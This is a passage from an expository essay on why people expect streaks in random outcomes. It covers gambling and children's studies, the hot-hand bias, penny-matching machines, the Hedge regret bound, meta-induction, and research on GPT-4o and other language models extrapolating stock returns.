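If streak-seeking draws people to gambling, regular gamblers should show more of it than other people. Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues (2014), in *Illusionary pattern detection in habitual gamblers*, gave a similar task to 92 regular casino gamblers and 72 other people of similar age, sex and education. The patterned machine's outcomes alternated with probability 0.7. Each correct prediction earned 10 cents, though only a few randomly chosen participants received their winnings. In the initial analysis, neither group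 clearly preferred a machine, and the difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.185).

They then noticed that 21 people, 16 of them gamblers, had never used one of the machines after practice, and excluded them. The remaining gamblers chose the random machine an average of 123 times and the alternating one 106 times (p = 0.030). The others had no significant preference. A significant preference in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and the direct comparison between them was still not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.064).

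Excluding people who never explored both machines is reasonable, but the researchers did it after looking at the data. More frequent gamblers chose the alternating machine less, with a correlation of −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Groups with more and less severe gambling problems did not differ significantly. The study provides only weak evidence for a plausible link between seeing streaks and gambling.

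### Children and the claim of a lasting default

An inherited expectation might appear early in life, before children have much experience with clumped resources or coin tosses. Wilke and colleagues tested 346 children aged 3 to 10 in Potsdam, New York, and in Berlin, along with 85 American students. In the first task, the children helped a rabbit along a path of 40 places, predicting whether each place had a carrot. They knew that half the places had carrots, and they learned after each guess whether they were right. The order was random. The researchers calculated the alternation probability implied by each child's guesses, where a value below 0.5 meant the child expected streaks.

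In the second task, the children tapped a picture of a basketball court to show where 50 raindrops would land. Each drop disappeared after a second. The researchers scored the patterns with the same statistic used for the 15 resources. Patterns that score below −1.96 count as clumped, those above 1.96 as evenly spread and those in between as random.

| Age | Number tested | Implied alternation, all 40 places | First 20 places | Last 20 places | Average raindrop score |
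|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 | −6.47 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 | −6.32 |
| 5 | 54 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | −5.73 |
| 6 | 47 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −5.51 |
| 7 | 46 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | −4.46 |
| 8 | 47 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.44 | −4.45 |
| 9 | 22 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.43 | −3.97 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.45 | −3.98 |
| All children | 346 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 | −5.33 |
| Adults | 85 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.49 | −2.64 |

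The younger children pulled the children's average on the carrot task down to 0.44. From age 8, averages were close to 0.5, and the adults leaned slightly towards alternation. In the raindrop task, every age group, including the adults, drew clumped rain on average, though the clumping weakened with age. No child produced an evenly spread pattern.

In a third task, participants arranged apples on a tree, where they were supposed to grow close to the sun, and birds' nests, which were supposed to be kept apart. Children were better at clumping items than at spreading them out. Overall, 63% of the children made the apples more clumped than the nests, rising from 53% at age 3 to 76% at age 10. Among adults, 87% did.

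Wilke and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of an evolved default that "decreases somewhat with age". The carrot task fits this description poorly. If experience gradually wore down an inborn expectation of streaks, the expectation should be strongest at 3, but it was strongest at 6. Perhaps many of the youngest children were just guessing. Random guessing would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08 over 40 guesses, and the figure for the three-year-olds was only slightly higher, at 0.10. If they were guessing, we can't tell from this task what three-year-olds expect, and the result at 6 could equally reflect several years of learning.

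In the raindrop task, 3-year-olds clumped their drops the most. But a small child who taps 50 times without moving the hand much will also produce clumps, and the researchers accept that motor skill may explain part of the change with age. It is harder to explain the adults' clumps by motor skill.

Between the first and second halves of the path, children aged 8 to 10 went from expecting slight alternation to expecting streaks, although they had seen only random outcomes. Adults moved from 0.56 to 0.49, closer to the true value of 0.5. People who started with a clumpy prior and updated it on random evidence would start below 0.5 and move up towards it, but no age group did this.

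On average, the adults here did not expect streaks, but the students at the slot machines did. These results contradict the claim that most people expect streaks in every kind of sequence throughout life. They fit a weaker claim, that expecting clumps comes easily, appears by about the age of 4 and can disappear in some tasks while persisting in others. Castel, Drolet and McGillivray (2012) discuss the possibility that a lifetime's experience of streaks builds up a general expectation of them, which would also fit this weaker claim.

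### The gambler's fallacy

Many people make the opposite mistake, betting on black after several reds in a row because they think black is due. This *gambler's fallacy* is a serious problem for the idea that people simply expect the latest outcome to repeat.

The same person can expect one kind of streak to end and another to continue. Thirty-two students in London predicted 200 spins of a simulated wheel that was half red and half blue, and stated their confidence before each spin. The longer a run of one colour, the less often they predicted that colour. But the more predictions in a row they had got right, the more confident they became about the next one, although their successes were as random as the colours. *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* similarly finds that people who firmly believed real coins had 50–50 odds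 still let their past success shape what they expected of their future success.

The length of the run also matters. Altmann and Burns's *Streak Biases in Decision Making* reports an experiment with 150 simulated coin flips. People tended to predict another head after a single head, but this tendency weakened at first as the run grew.

One explanation is that people learn different expectations for different sources. Human skill can be streaky because confidence, fatigue and concentration last for a while. By contrast, drawing a card from a pack without putting it back makes its colour less likely on the next draw. The carrot game was similar because exactly 20 of the 40 places had carrots. Each carrot found left fewer for the rest of the path, so a player who kept count had some reason to expect a change after a run. On this account, the gambler's fallacy is also a prior used outside its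 training environment, in this case an environment where supplies run out.

The slot-machine experiment fits this explanation less well. A slot machine involves no skill, and Scheibehenne and colleagues point out that it should have prompted the gambler's fallacy if anything did. Most students expected streaks instead. But they had learned beforehand that one machine was flawed, so unlike roulette players, they had reason to look for a pattern.

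Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues suggest that the two fallacies have a common source, because in both people see streaks that are not there. Ruma Falk and Clifford Konold showed people grids of filled and empty squares and asked how random they looked. People rated grids with an alternation probability of about 0.60 to 0.65 as the most random. A truly random sequence looks too streaky to someone with this idea of chance. They expect a streak to end if they are sure it comes from a fair coin, but if they are unsure, they may conclude that something is causing the streaks and bet that they will continue.

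This explains both fallacies but gives up much of the foraging hypothesis, because it attributes the mistake to a belief about what chance looks like, which doesn't require an inherited expectation about berries. It also predicts opposite bets depending on what a person believes about the source, so researchers testing it would need to measure that belief separately before looking at the bets.

### The hot hand in basketball

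The research began in 1985, when Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky asked 100 basketball fans whether players are more likely to score after two or three hits than after two or three misses, and 91 said yes. According to *Metacognitive Awareness and the Hot Hand*, the three researchers then looked for this pattern in the shots of professional players, the free throws of the Boston Celtics and the shots of players at Cornell University, and found none. For three decades, belief in the hot hand was a standard example of people seeing patterns in random data.

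The economists Miller and Sanjurjo (2014) challenged this conclusion in *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*. They argued that records of games can't settle the matter, because players who feel hot attempt harder shots and opponents guard them more closely. So they had eight Spanish semi-professionals shoot under controlled conditions, in two phases six months apart. On average, players shot better after a streak of hits, though some did worse after recent success. One player took 300 shots in each of six sessions and had hot spells in nearly all of them. Teammates could tell who tended to become hot. Miller and Sanjurjo also applied their methods to the Cornell data from 1985 and found a hot hand there too.

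They later found an error in the usual way of checking for streaks. Suppose someone flips a fair coin three times, records what share of the flips right after a head were also heads, and repeats this many times, leaving out any set of three in which no flip follows a head. The average share will approach 5/12, not the one half that people might expect, as a list of the eight equally likely sequences shows.

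| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | – | undefined |
| TTT | 0 | – | undefined |

Six sequences have a defined share, and all six are equally likely, so the expected share is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0}{6} = \frac{5}{12} \approx 0.417.$$

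Across all the sequences, eight flips follow a head, and four of those are heads, as expected from a fair coin. The bias arises from calculating the share within each sequence and then averaging those shares equally. HHH has two heads that follow heads, but it counts no more than HTT, where a single tail follows a head. By symmetry, the expected share of heads among flips that follow a tail is 7/12.

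The 1985 researchers calculated shares of this kind for each player and treated scoring about equally often after hits and after misses as a sign of randomness. But a coin measured the same way would appear to land heads less often after a run of heads, so players who scored equally often after both were streakier than a coin. The bias shrinks as the sequences get longer and grows if one counts only shots that follow several hits in a row. After correcting for it, Miller and Sanjurjo estimated that the Cornell players were 13 percentage points more likely to score after three or more hits than after three or more misses, with a standard error of 4.7 points.

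Researchers still disagree about how large the effect is in real games. Even a corrected comparison may understate it, because a few recent hits don't reliably show whether a player is hot. But the 91 fans were at least partly right. Basketball isn't designed to be random, and expecting streaks seems to suit it reasonably well.

The correction doesn't undermine the experiments on slot machines, carrots and coins. In those experiments, the researchers controlled the odds and measured people's guesses, so they didn't need to estimate whether the outcomes were streaky. But the correction does suggest another possible origin for the gambler's fallacy. Anyone who watched many short runs of coin flips, and remembered from each run how often heads followed heads, would come to believe that coins tend to alternate.

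### What a false expectation of streaks costs

Scheibehenne et al. and Wilke et al. both argue that expecting streaks is a sensible default, because it helps when outcomes are streaky and does no harm when they are random.

As a statement about accuracy, this is correct for a fair coin. The students at the slot machines guessed in a streaky way on the random machine and still got 49.8% right. But it holds only when both outcomes are equally likely. Suppose that 70% of the bushes in a wood have berries and that each bush is independent of the others. Someone who always predicts berries is right 70% of the time. Someone who predicts that the last bush's result will repeat is right when two neighbouring bushes both have berries or both lack them, which happens only 58% of the time:

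$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

The repeat rule loses 12 points on a perfectly random sequence because it gives too much weight to the last outcome and too little to the *base rate*, which is how common each outcome is overall. Nearly all the experiments that inspired the argument used equal base rates, but real resources rarely have them.

The argument also considers only predictions, but gamblers decide whether to bet and how much. On a roulette wheel with a single zero, a bet on red loses on average 1/37 of the stake. Somebody who bets $10 on each of 100 spins expects to lose about $27. If a belief in streaks leads the same person to raise the bet to $20 on half of those spins, the expected loss rises to about $41, though the predictions are as accurate as before. If people would have stayed at home without the belief, everything they lose that night is due to it.

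Some evidence suggests that gamblers behave this way. Wilke, Scheibehenne and colleagues cite findings that roulette players often bet on more numbers after winning than after losing, that lottery players tend to exchange winning tickets for more tickets instead of cash, and that shops sell more lottery tickets after selling a winning one. But none of these findings isolates a belief in streaks. A roulette player who has just won also has more money to bet with, and a winning ticket can bring a shop publicity. Miller and Sanjurjo reviewed the wider literature, including attempts to explain investors' trend-following in the same way. They concluded that few studies show that people hold a false belief in streaks strongly enough for it to matter much economically.

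Gamblers also lose money by expecting a streak to end. A roulette player who is sure that black is due has as much reason to raise the stake as one who is sure that red is hot, and both lose an average of 1/37 of what they bet. The harm comes from believing that the next spin is predictable at all, so a gambler who stopped expecting streaks would save nothing if they adopted the gambler's fallacy instead.

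Even the narrow point about accuracy does not hold against a person or machine that studies the guesser's habits, because the repeat rule can then score well below 50%.

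## Penny matching against an opponent who learns

In penny matching, two players secretly choose heads or tails and then show their coins. The matcher wins both pennies if the coins agree, and the other player wins both if they differ. Each can profit by predicting the other's choice.

Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability $p$ and the other player independently shows heads with probability $q$. The chance that the coins agree is

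$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

If $p$ is one half, the last term disappears and the matcher wins half the time, whatever the other player does. At any other value, the opponent can win more than half the rounds. If $p$ is 0.6, for example, an opponent who always shows tails wins 60% of them. The same reasoning applies to the other player, so in the game's only Nash equilibrium both show heads half the time. Over many rounds the choices must also be independent, because a player who alternates between heads and tails shows heads half the time but is perfectly predictable.

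Equilibrium play protects a player but earns nothing. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) observes that avoiding losses is easy, but recognizing that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

### Two machines at Bell Laboratories

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon each built a machine at Bell Laboratories that played penny matching against their colleagues. Hagelbarger built his as a step towards a computer that could adjust to a changing environment. *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) suggested that such a computer might be valuable to the telephone industry, whose many customers had changing needs.

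*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how both machines worked. SEER played as the matcher. Before each play, it sorted its position into one of eight situations, based on whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last play.

For each situation, SEER stored a counter and a short record of results. The counter started at zero, rose by one whenever repeating would have won and fell by one whenever changing would have won. It stopped at +3 and −3, so old evidence soon stopped mattering. The record showed how many of the last two plays in that situation SEER had won. After two wins, SEER followed the counter. After one win, it followed the counter with odds of three to one. After two losses, it chose at random, which limited how much an opponent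 could gain by working out its habits.

SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3%, about 320 more than half. Random guessing would give a standard deviation of about 49 wins over that many plays, so this small edge was almost certainly real.

Shannon's machine used about half as many relays, the electrical switches that served as its memory. It also sorted play into eight situations, but defined them from the human player's side. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes Shannon's list, which includes the situation where the player loses, plays differently and then wins. For each situation, the machine stored only what the player had done next on the last two occasions. If the player had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted the player would do it again. Otherwise it played at random.

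A player who changes sides every time would win half the time against a coin, but would lose every round to this machine after the first ten. Only four of the eight situations can arise with such a player, and the machine plays at random only in the first two rounds and on its first two visits to each situation, which makes at most ten rounds.

According to Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014), the writer William Poundstone reports that Shannon was the only person tested who could beat his machine. That is an anecdote, but better figures exist for the contest between the two machines. Hagelbarger wrote that the laboratory built a third machine to umpire several thousand games between them, and that the smaller of the two won "about 55-45".

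Breazu and colleagues repeated the match in software. Shannon's machine won all ten games of 200 plays, by an average of 112.8 to 87.2, although SEER was ahead in three of them after 50 plays. The rules suggest that Shannon's machine won because it sorted SEER's play into the same situations that SEER itself used. SEER was most predictable after winning twice in a situation, and it had often done the same thing both times, which was the pattern Shannon's machine bet on. A newer program that matched longer stretches of past play beat both machines.

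### People against predictors

*Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) tested a more elaborate predictor on 30 volunteers. The program hid a treasure on the left or right, and the volunteer won the round by digging on the same side. The program classified volunteers by how many steps ahead they were thinking. At level 0, a volunteer digs where the treasure was last time, which is the repeat rule from the oatmeal example. At level 1, she reasons that the hider expects this and will avoid that side, so she digs on the other one. Each further level adds another step of reasoning, but with only two sides the choices start to repeat after four levels.

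During play, the program estimated how likely each volunteer was to change level after a win and after a loss. It then usually hid the treasure where, by those estimates, the volunteer was less likely to dig. It kept some randomness in its choices to make them harder to predict.

After 150 rounds, 27 of the 30 volunteers had lost. If every game had been a fair coin toss, 27 or more would lose about four times in a million. The same people, who didn't know that the programs differed, also played 150 rounds against one that hid the treasure at random. On average they broke even, so whatever habits they had did them no harm there.

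People can become less predictable when they have a reason to, according to evidence reviewed in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021). In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu found that people produced more random sequences when playing penny matching than when asked to make up a random series. Allen Neuringer (1986) repeatedly gave people statistics on their sequences, such as how often they alternated. Eventually their sequences were indistinguishable from a computer's, at least on those measures. Studies of tennis serves and penalty kicks suggest that professional athletes also randomize well.

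But a much larger group did not manage to choose randomly. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, needed unpredictable human choices to control a set of physics experiments. They recruited about 100,000 people to type zeros and ones in an online game, where players scored when an algorithm failed to predict their choices. The players made over 97 million choices. Adjacent choices differed 64% of the time, which is within the range that people in Falk and Konold's study rated as most random. No comparison group played without the algorithm, so the players may have alternated even more without it.

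A player who changes sides 64% of the time expects to win 50 rounds in 100 against a coin. Against an opponent who always bets on a change, the same player expects to win 36 and lose 64, for a net loss of 28 pennies. The player behaves the same way in both cases, so the loss comes from the opponent predicting the habit.

An opponent who models a player's choices also becomes predictable. Brockbank and Vul had 194 students play 300 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against one of eight programs, each of which exploited a different regularity in the student's choices. The two simplest programs each kept three counts. One program counted how often a student repeated the last choice, switched to the one that beats it or switched to the one that loses to it. Most students beat these two programs, with 17 of 21 finishing ahead of one and 22 of 26 finishing ahead of the other. To win, they had to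 find a pattern in how the program responded to them.

The three most complex programs each kept 27 counts, such as how often a student made each choice after each combination of the previous two choices, and all three won on average. Against the two most successful, only 4 of 20 and 4 of 26 students finished level or ahead. The rest would have done better by choosing at random. Brockbank and Vul cannot tell whether the students remembered too little or failed to work out how to use what they remembered.

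### Spreading trust over several rules

Randomizing is safe, but it can't exploit a real pattern in the opponent's choices. A learner who doesn't know which pattern to expect might track how well several rules have predicted and always follow the best one so far. This often works, but Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that an adversary can make each rule fail as soon as the learner adopts it. An adversary who knows any other deterministic method of naming heads or tails can defeat it in the same way, even though either "always heads" or "always tails" would have been right at least half the time.

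The remedy is to spread trust over all the rules and shift it gradually. The best-known method is Hedge, also called multiplicative or exponential weights, whose name goes back to work by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire in 1997. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. In each round the learner picks a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows its prediction. When the outcome is known, each rule incurs a loss between 0 and 1, here 0 if its prediction was right and 1 if it was wrong. The learner then multiplies each rule's weight by

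$$e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets how fast trust moves.

*Regret* is how much worse a learner did than the best single rule in a fixed set, judged in hindsight. Hedge keeps it small on every possible sequence of outcomes, without assuming that any sequence is more likely than another. The proof tracks the sum of the weights over $T$ rounds with $N$ rules. Write $L_{\text{best}}$ for the total loss of the best rule and $L_{\text{Hedge}}$ for Hedge's expected total loss. The sum starts at $N$ and can never end below the best rule's own weight, $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$. But whenever Hedge expects a loss of $\ell$ in a round, a standard inequality shows that the new sum is at most $e^{-\eta \ell + \eta^2/8}$ times the old one. Together these give

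$$e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}} \le N e^{-\eta L_{\text{Hedge}} + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$L_{\text{Hedge}} - L_{\text{best}} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small $\eta$ makes the first term large, because trust moves too slowly, and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which gives

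$$\text{expected regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

Take 250 rounds and two rules, "repeat" and "switch". Then $\eta$ is about 0.149, so each mistake cuts a rule's weight by about 14%, and the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{250 \times 0.693}{2}} \approx 9.3 \text{ predictions.}$$

Suppose "switch" is right 175 times and "repeat" 75 times. Hedge's expected score is at least about 165 correct predictions. It begins by following each rule half the time. Once "switch" is 10 correct predictions ahead, Hedge follows it 82% of the time, and at 30 ahead, 99% of the time. If outcomes had tended to repeat instead, reversing the two scores, the same guarantee would have held for "repeat". A learner who always followed the wrong rule would have been right only 75 times, a much larger loss than the 9 or 10 correct predictions Hedge gives up.

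The guarantee can't be much better than this. On average, any method predicts 125 of 250 fair coin flips correctly, but whichever of the two rules does better predicts about 131. No method can therefore guarantee a regret below about 6.

Adding rules raises the bound slowly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. With 1,000 rules instead of two, it rises from about 9 to about 29. If the number of rounds isn't known beforehand, $\eta$ has to fall as play goes on, and one published version of the guarantee then allows a regret of about 23 with two rules.

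Students have since applied the method to the game that Shannon and Hagelbarger played. Satat's project, *Mind Reader*, used exponential weights to combine 26 predictors, including versions of Shannon's and Hagelbarger's machines. In a game to 500 points against a computer that chose at random, the program was wrong half the time and came to favour none of its predictors. Freund supervised Elliott's thesis, *Online MindReader Game Utilizing Weighted Hedging Trees*, which put a related program online for anyone to play against.

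### Meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz has built a philosophical argument on results of this kind. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future, by pointing to its past success, because that would use induction to defend induction. Hans Reichenbach tried a more modest defence in the 1930s. He argued that induction will find stable frequencies if nature has them, and that no method can succeed if it has none. The second claim is false, since events without stable frequencies might still follow some other pattern, or a clairvoyant might foresee them.

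Schurz answers by applying induction to methods instead of events. His *meta-induction*, which he also offers as a way to choose among rules of thumb, works much like Hedge. If a clairvoyant had the best record, a meta-inductivist would come to follow them. His argument has two steps. First, it can be proved mathematically that meta-induction will do nearly as well as the best available method, whatever happens. Second, ordinary induction has so far done better than rivals such as astrology, so a meta-inductivist should favour it now. The second step uses past success, but Schurz thinks this is no longer circular because the first step relies on mathematics alone.

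This seems to clash with Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem. Schurz repeats an old objection to the theorem's uniform average, which he says amounts to a prior that makes all sequences equally likely. This prior gives zero total probability to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, although there are infinitely many of them. Wolpert replies that the theorem doesn't need that prior, because one can average over all possible priors instead. Schurz answers that this brings back the same uniform prior one level up, as a prior over priors. For example, if every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half.

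Wolpert also imagines a contrary learner that does the opposite of what meta-induction recommends. For every prior on which meta-induction does well, there is another on which the contrary learner does equally well. Schurz accepts this but points out that his guarantee covers only methods whose predictions the meta-inductive learner can see. If the contrary learner's predictions were visible and successful, meta-induction would follow them.

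The two positions are mathematically compatible. The theorem compares average scores over all sequences, while a regret bound compares the learner with particular rules on the same sequence. On fair coin flips, Hedge's expected score is 125 out of 250, the same as any other method's. Its advantage is that it never falls far behind the better of its rules, whereas "repeat" or "switch" alone can. The theorem doesn't settle whether this makes Hedge the rational choice, because that depends on how much one values protection against the worst case.

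Sterkenburg thinks that Schurz's argument proves a good deal, but less than it is meant to. It works only if science has an overwhelmingly better record than the other methods, because many weaker methods can together outweigh the best one. For example, if Hedge were set up for 250 rounds and 1,001 methods, and science were 10 correct predictions ahead of each of the others, science would have only about a tenth of the weight. Hedge's prediction could then differ sharply from the scientific one.

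The argument also justifies following science only "for now". Science leads today because of its past success, but a rival could overtake it, and meta-induction would then favor the rival. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz responds with a method meant to support general claims as well as the next prediction. He concedes that laws supposed to hold forever need further principles. In *Crossing levels*, Henderson (2023) goes further than Sterkenburg and denies that the argument justifies ordinary induction.

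A third difficulty is that people keep inventing new methods. Sterkenburg (2019), in a sequel with the same main title, argues that the guarantee must hold for a growing pool of methods. Schurz has a theorem for growing pools, provided that the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and indetermination in the meta-inductive approach to induction*, objects to the other step, the claim that meta-induction selects ordinary induction in the actual world.

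### What the guarantee leaves out

A learner can have no regret and still do badly, because regret measures performance only against the rules in its set. Suppose outcomes run heads, heads, tails, tails, over and over. "Repeat" and "switch" are each right half the time, and Hedge with those two rules does about as well. A rule that predicts the opposite of the outcome two rounds earlier is right every time, but Hedge can't use it unless it is in the set.

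A change in the world partway through raises the same problem. If "switch" is right 70% of the time for 125 rounds and "repeat" is right 70% of the time for the next 125, each rule ends with about 125 correct predictions, so matching the better one is no better than guessing. The designer can add every rule that starts with one of the two and changes to the other once. That makes 500 rules and raises the bound to about 28. The rule that changes at the right moment is right about 175 times, so Hedge's expected score is at least about 147. But the designer has to anticipate that the world might change, and a world that changed often would need many more rules.

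Hedge also works only if its random draw stays secret until the opponent has moved. An opponent who knows only the weights can't defeat it, but one who sees the draw can make every prediction wrong while one of the two rules is right at least half the time. Schurz considers this restriction unacceptable in an answer to Hume, who allowed no assumptions about what nature might do. He proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their predictions between heads and tails in proportion to the weights, so that their average success is close to that of the weighted forecast. Sterkenburg finds it simpler to let a single learner state a probability, such as a 70% chance of heads, and score that. Neither proposal helps a penny-matching player, who must show one coin as either heads or tails.

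The last gap appears when the opponent's later moves depend on the learner's earlier ones. Regret compares the learner with each rule on the moves the opponent actually made, but the opponent might have moved differently against that rule. Suppose a Hedge player meets Shannon's machine for 250 rounds, and strict alternation would have beaten 175 of the moves the machine made. Hedge would then be guaranteed about 165 wins. But a player who actually alternated would have won far fewer than 175 rounds, because Shannon's machine would have detected the alternation within ten rounds and won all the rest.

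## Forecasting stock returns from past returns

Thousands of traders on a stock exchange study the same past prices, whereas in penny matching a single opponent studies one player's habits. Each trader hopes to act on a pattern before the others do. If enough money follows a pattern, the pattern weakens, even if no trader wants any particular investor to lose. Anyone who learned it from older data may go on trusting it.

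A stock's return is the percentage change in its value over a period, including any dividends. *Extrapolation* means forecasting that a recent trend will continue, so an investor who extrapolates expects high returns from stocks that have recently had them.

### How competition wears out a pattern

Suppose old records show that a stock that rises 5% in one week usually gains about another 1% in the next. A share that cost $100 last Monday costs $105 today, so everybody who knows the records expects it to reach $106 next week. They buy now, which pushes the price to $106 today and leaves no gain for next week. If they overreact and bid the price up to $108, it will probably fall back. Rises then tend to come before falls, and buying after a rise, which used to make money, loses money.

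Traders who sell after rises should in principle remove a reversal pattern in the same way. But betting against the crowd is risky and trading costs money, so only measurement can show how much of the pattern competition removes.

McLean and Pontiff (2017), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict which stocks would do better than others. Compared with their returns in those studies, portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less in data from outside the studies' samples and 58% less after publication.

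The 26% decline may reflect luck. Researchers who try many variables will find some that predicted returns only by chance, and those won't keep working. McLean and Pontiff treat this figure as the most that luck could explain and attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it. They also found that predictors with the highest original returns declined the most. Trading would produce that result, but so would luck, because the predictors that benefited most from luck would also lose the most. They found that returns stayed higher among volatile stocks that are hard to trade. This is better evidence that trading reduced the returns, because those patterns would be the most expensive to exploit.

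*Why and how systematic strategies decay* gives more weight to luck. It measures how much each predictor's Sharpe ratio declines, meaning its return above that of cash divided by how much the return fluctuates. The year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in decline among predictors, with newer ones declining more. Faster competition could cause this, but so could more searching, which turns up more accidental patterns. The other important variables, including the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor, all suggest accidental patterns.

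On either account, the average predictor kept some of its value. Competition seems to weaken most published patterns without erasing them, and these averages don't show that it reverses them. Evidence of reversal has to come from returns over a few weeks.

### People in the Forcerank contests

In *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, Da, Huang and Jin (2020) studied forecasts from Forcerank, a website that ran weekly contests in 2016 and 2017. Participants ranked ten stocks, usually from one industry, by how well they expected each to do over the coming week. They couldn't see one another's rankings.

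For each stock, the researchers averaged the participants' rankings and estimated how this average depended on the stock's returns in each of the previous 12 weeks. Higher returns in any of these weeks went with a better average ranking, but older returns mattered much less. A return from four weeks earlier counted only about 9% as much as the latest one. Bad returns counted more than good ones, and financial professionals relied on recent returns less than other participants did.

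The stocks that participants ranked high tended to do worse afterwards than the ones they ranked low. Weekly and monthly returns have long tended to reverse, but the high-ranked stocks still did worse after Da and colleagues controlled for this. A portfolio that bought the low-ranked stocks and bet against the high-ranked ones would have earned about 0.07% a day, or 18% a year. An investor who changed holdings every week would lose some of this to trading costs.

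Da and colleagues treat the contests as a sample of the thinking of many investors, since a few participants can't move the market themselves. They found that purchases by short-term traders at a brokerage depended on past returns in a similar way. To explain why better-informed traders don't remove the error, they built a model in which some investors extrapolate and others know what stocks are worth. The informed investors dislike risk, so they correct the error only partly. The model implies a larger error where extrapolators dominate, and the rankings were more misleading for stocks in which institutions held a smaller share.

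### GPT-4o in the same contests

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, entered GPT-4o in 1,283 of these contests. GPT-4o is a language model, which learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and was one of OpenAI's leading models when the study began. The researchers gave it only a grid of ten stocks' returns over 12 weeks, without names or dates that might have let it recall what happened next.

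Like people, GPT-4o gave high rankings to stocks with high recent returns. It gave the latest week's return more than ten times as much weight as the previous week's, while people gave it about three times as much. The stocks it ranked higher tended to do worse than those it ranked lower, and the part of its rankings explained by past returns was the most reliably wrong.

Past returns explained 35% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings and only 4% of the variation in people's. This doesn't show that the model had a stronger bias, because people also had news and company accounts, while the model had only past returns. Its mistake of ranking recent winners first is more informative, because it could just as easily have ranked recent losers first, and the research on reversals is famous enough that its training text probably covered it.

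Several checks suggest that this extrapolation is general. GPT-4o extrapolated about as much in simulated contests from 2024, after its training data ended. It also did so when it was given price charts instead of numbers. When Chen and colleagues presented the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flows, the weights it gave them hardly changed.

They also asked GPT-4o to forecast the whole American stock market's return over the next six months from the last 12 monthly returns of the S&P 500 index. Actual returns did not reliably depend on those months, but GPT-4o again put the most weight on the latest month. Then they replaced the real returns with simulated ones whose *autocorrelation* they controlled. Autocorrelation ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive when high months tend to follow high months and negative when high and low months tend to alternate. At −0.9, about 86% of months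 fall on the opposite side of the average from the month before.

| Autocorrelation of monthly returns | What a month 1 point above average implies for the next six months | GPT-4o's weight on the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 points above average | 6.6 |
| 0 | no difference | 6.4 |
| −0.9 | 0.2 points below average | 5.9 |

The last two columns use different units, so only the changes down each column matter. The right forecast depends heavily on the autocorrelation, but GPT-4o's forecasts barely changed with it. Twelve months are too few to distinguish a weak pattern from chance, but the zigzag produced by an autocorrelation of −0.9 should be easy to see.

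On the S&P 500 task, forecasts by OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.67 to 0.74 with GPT-4o's. Their weights on past returns were also close to GPT-4o's.

Chen and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4o by changing its instructions. Its original weight on the latest month was 9.17. Advice to apply a suitable statistical model lowered this to 7.61. The weight fell furthest, to 6.21 (about 30% below the original), when they summarized research by Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer on investors' extrapolation and told the model to consider whether the recent pattern would persist or reverse. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Green, notes that the models make these errors despite their demonstrable knowledge of the concepts involved.

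### Retraining a model to stop extrapolating

If instructions don't remove the habit, further training might. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, tried this with Qwen3-32B, a model whose internal numbers anyone can download and change. They began with artificial series, for which they knew the best possible forecast. Each new value was a fraction $\rho$ of the previous value plus a random shock:

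$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

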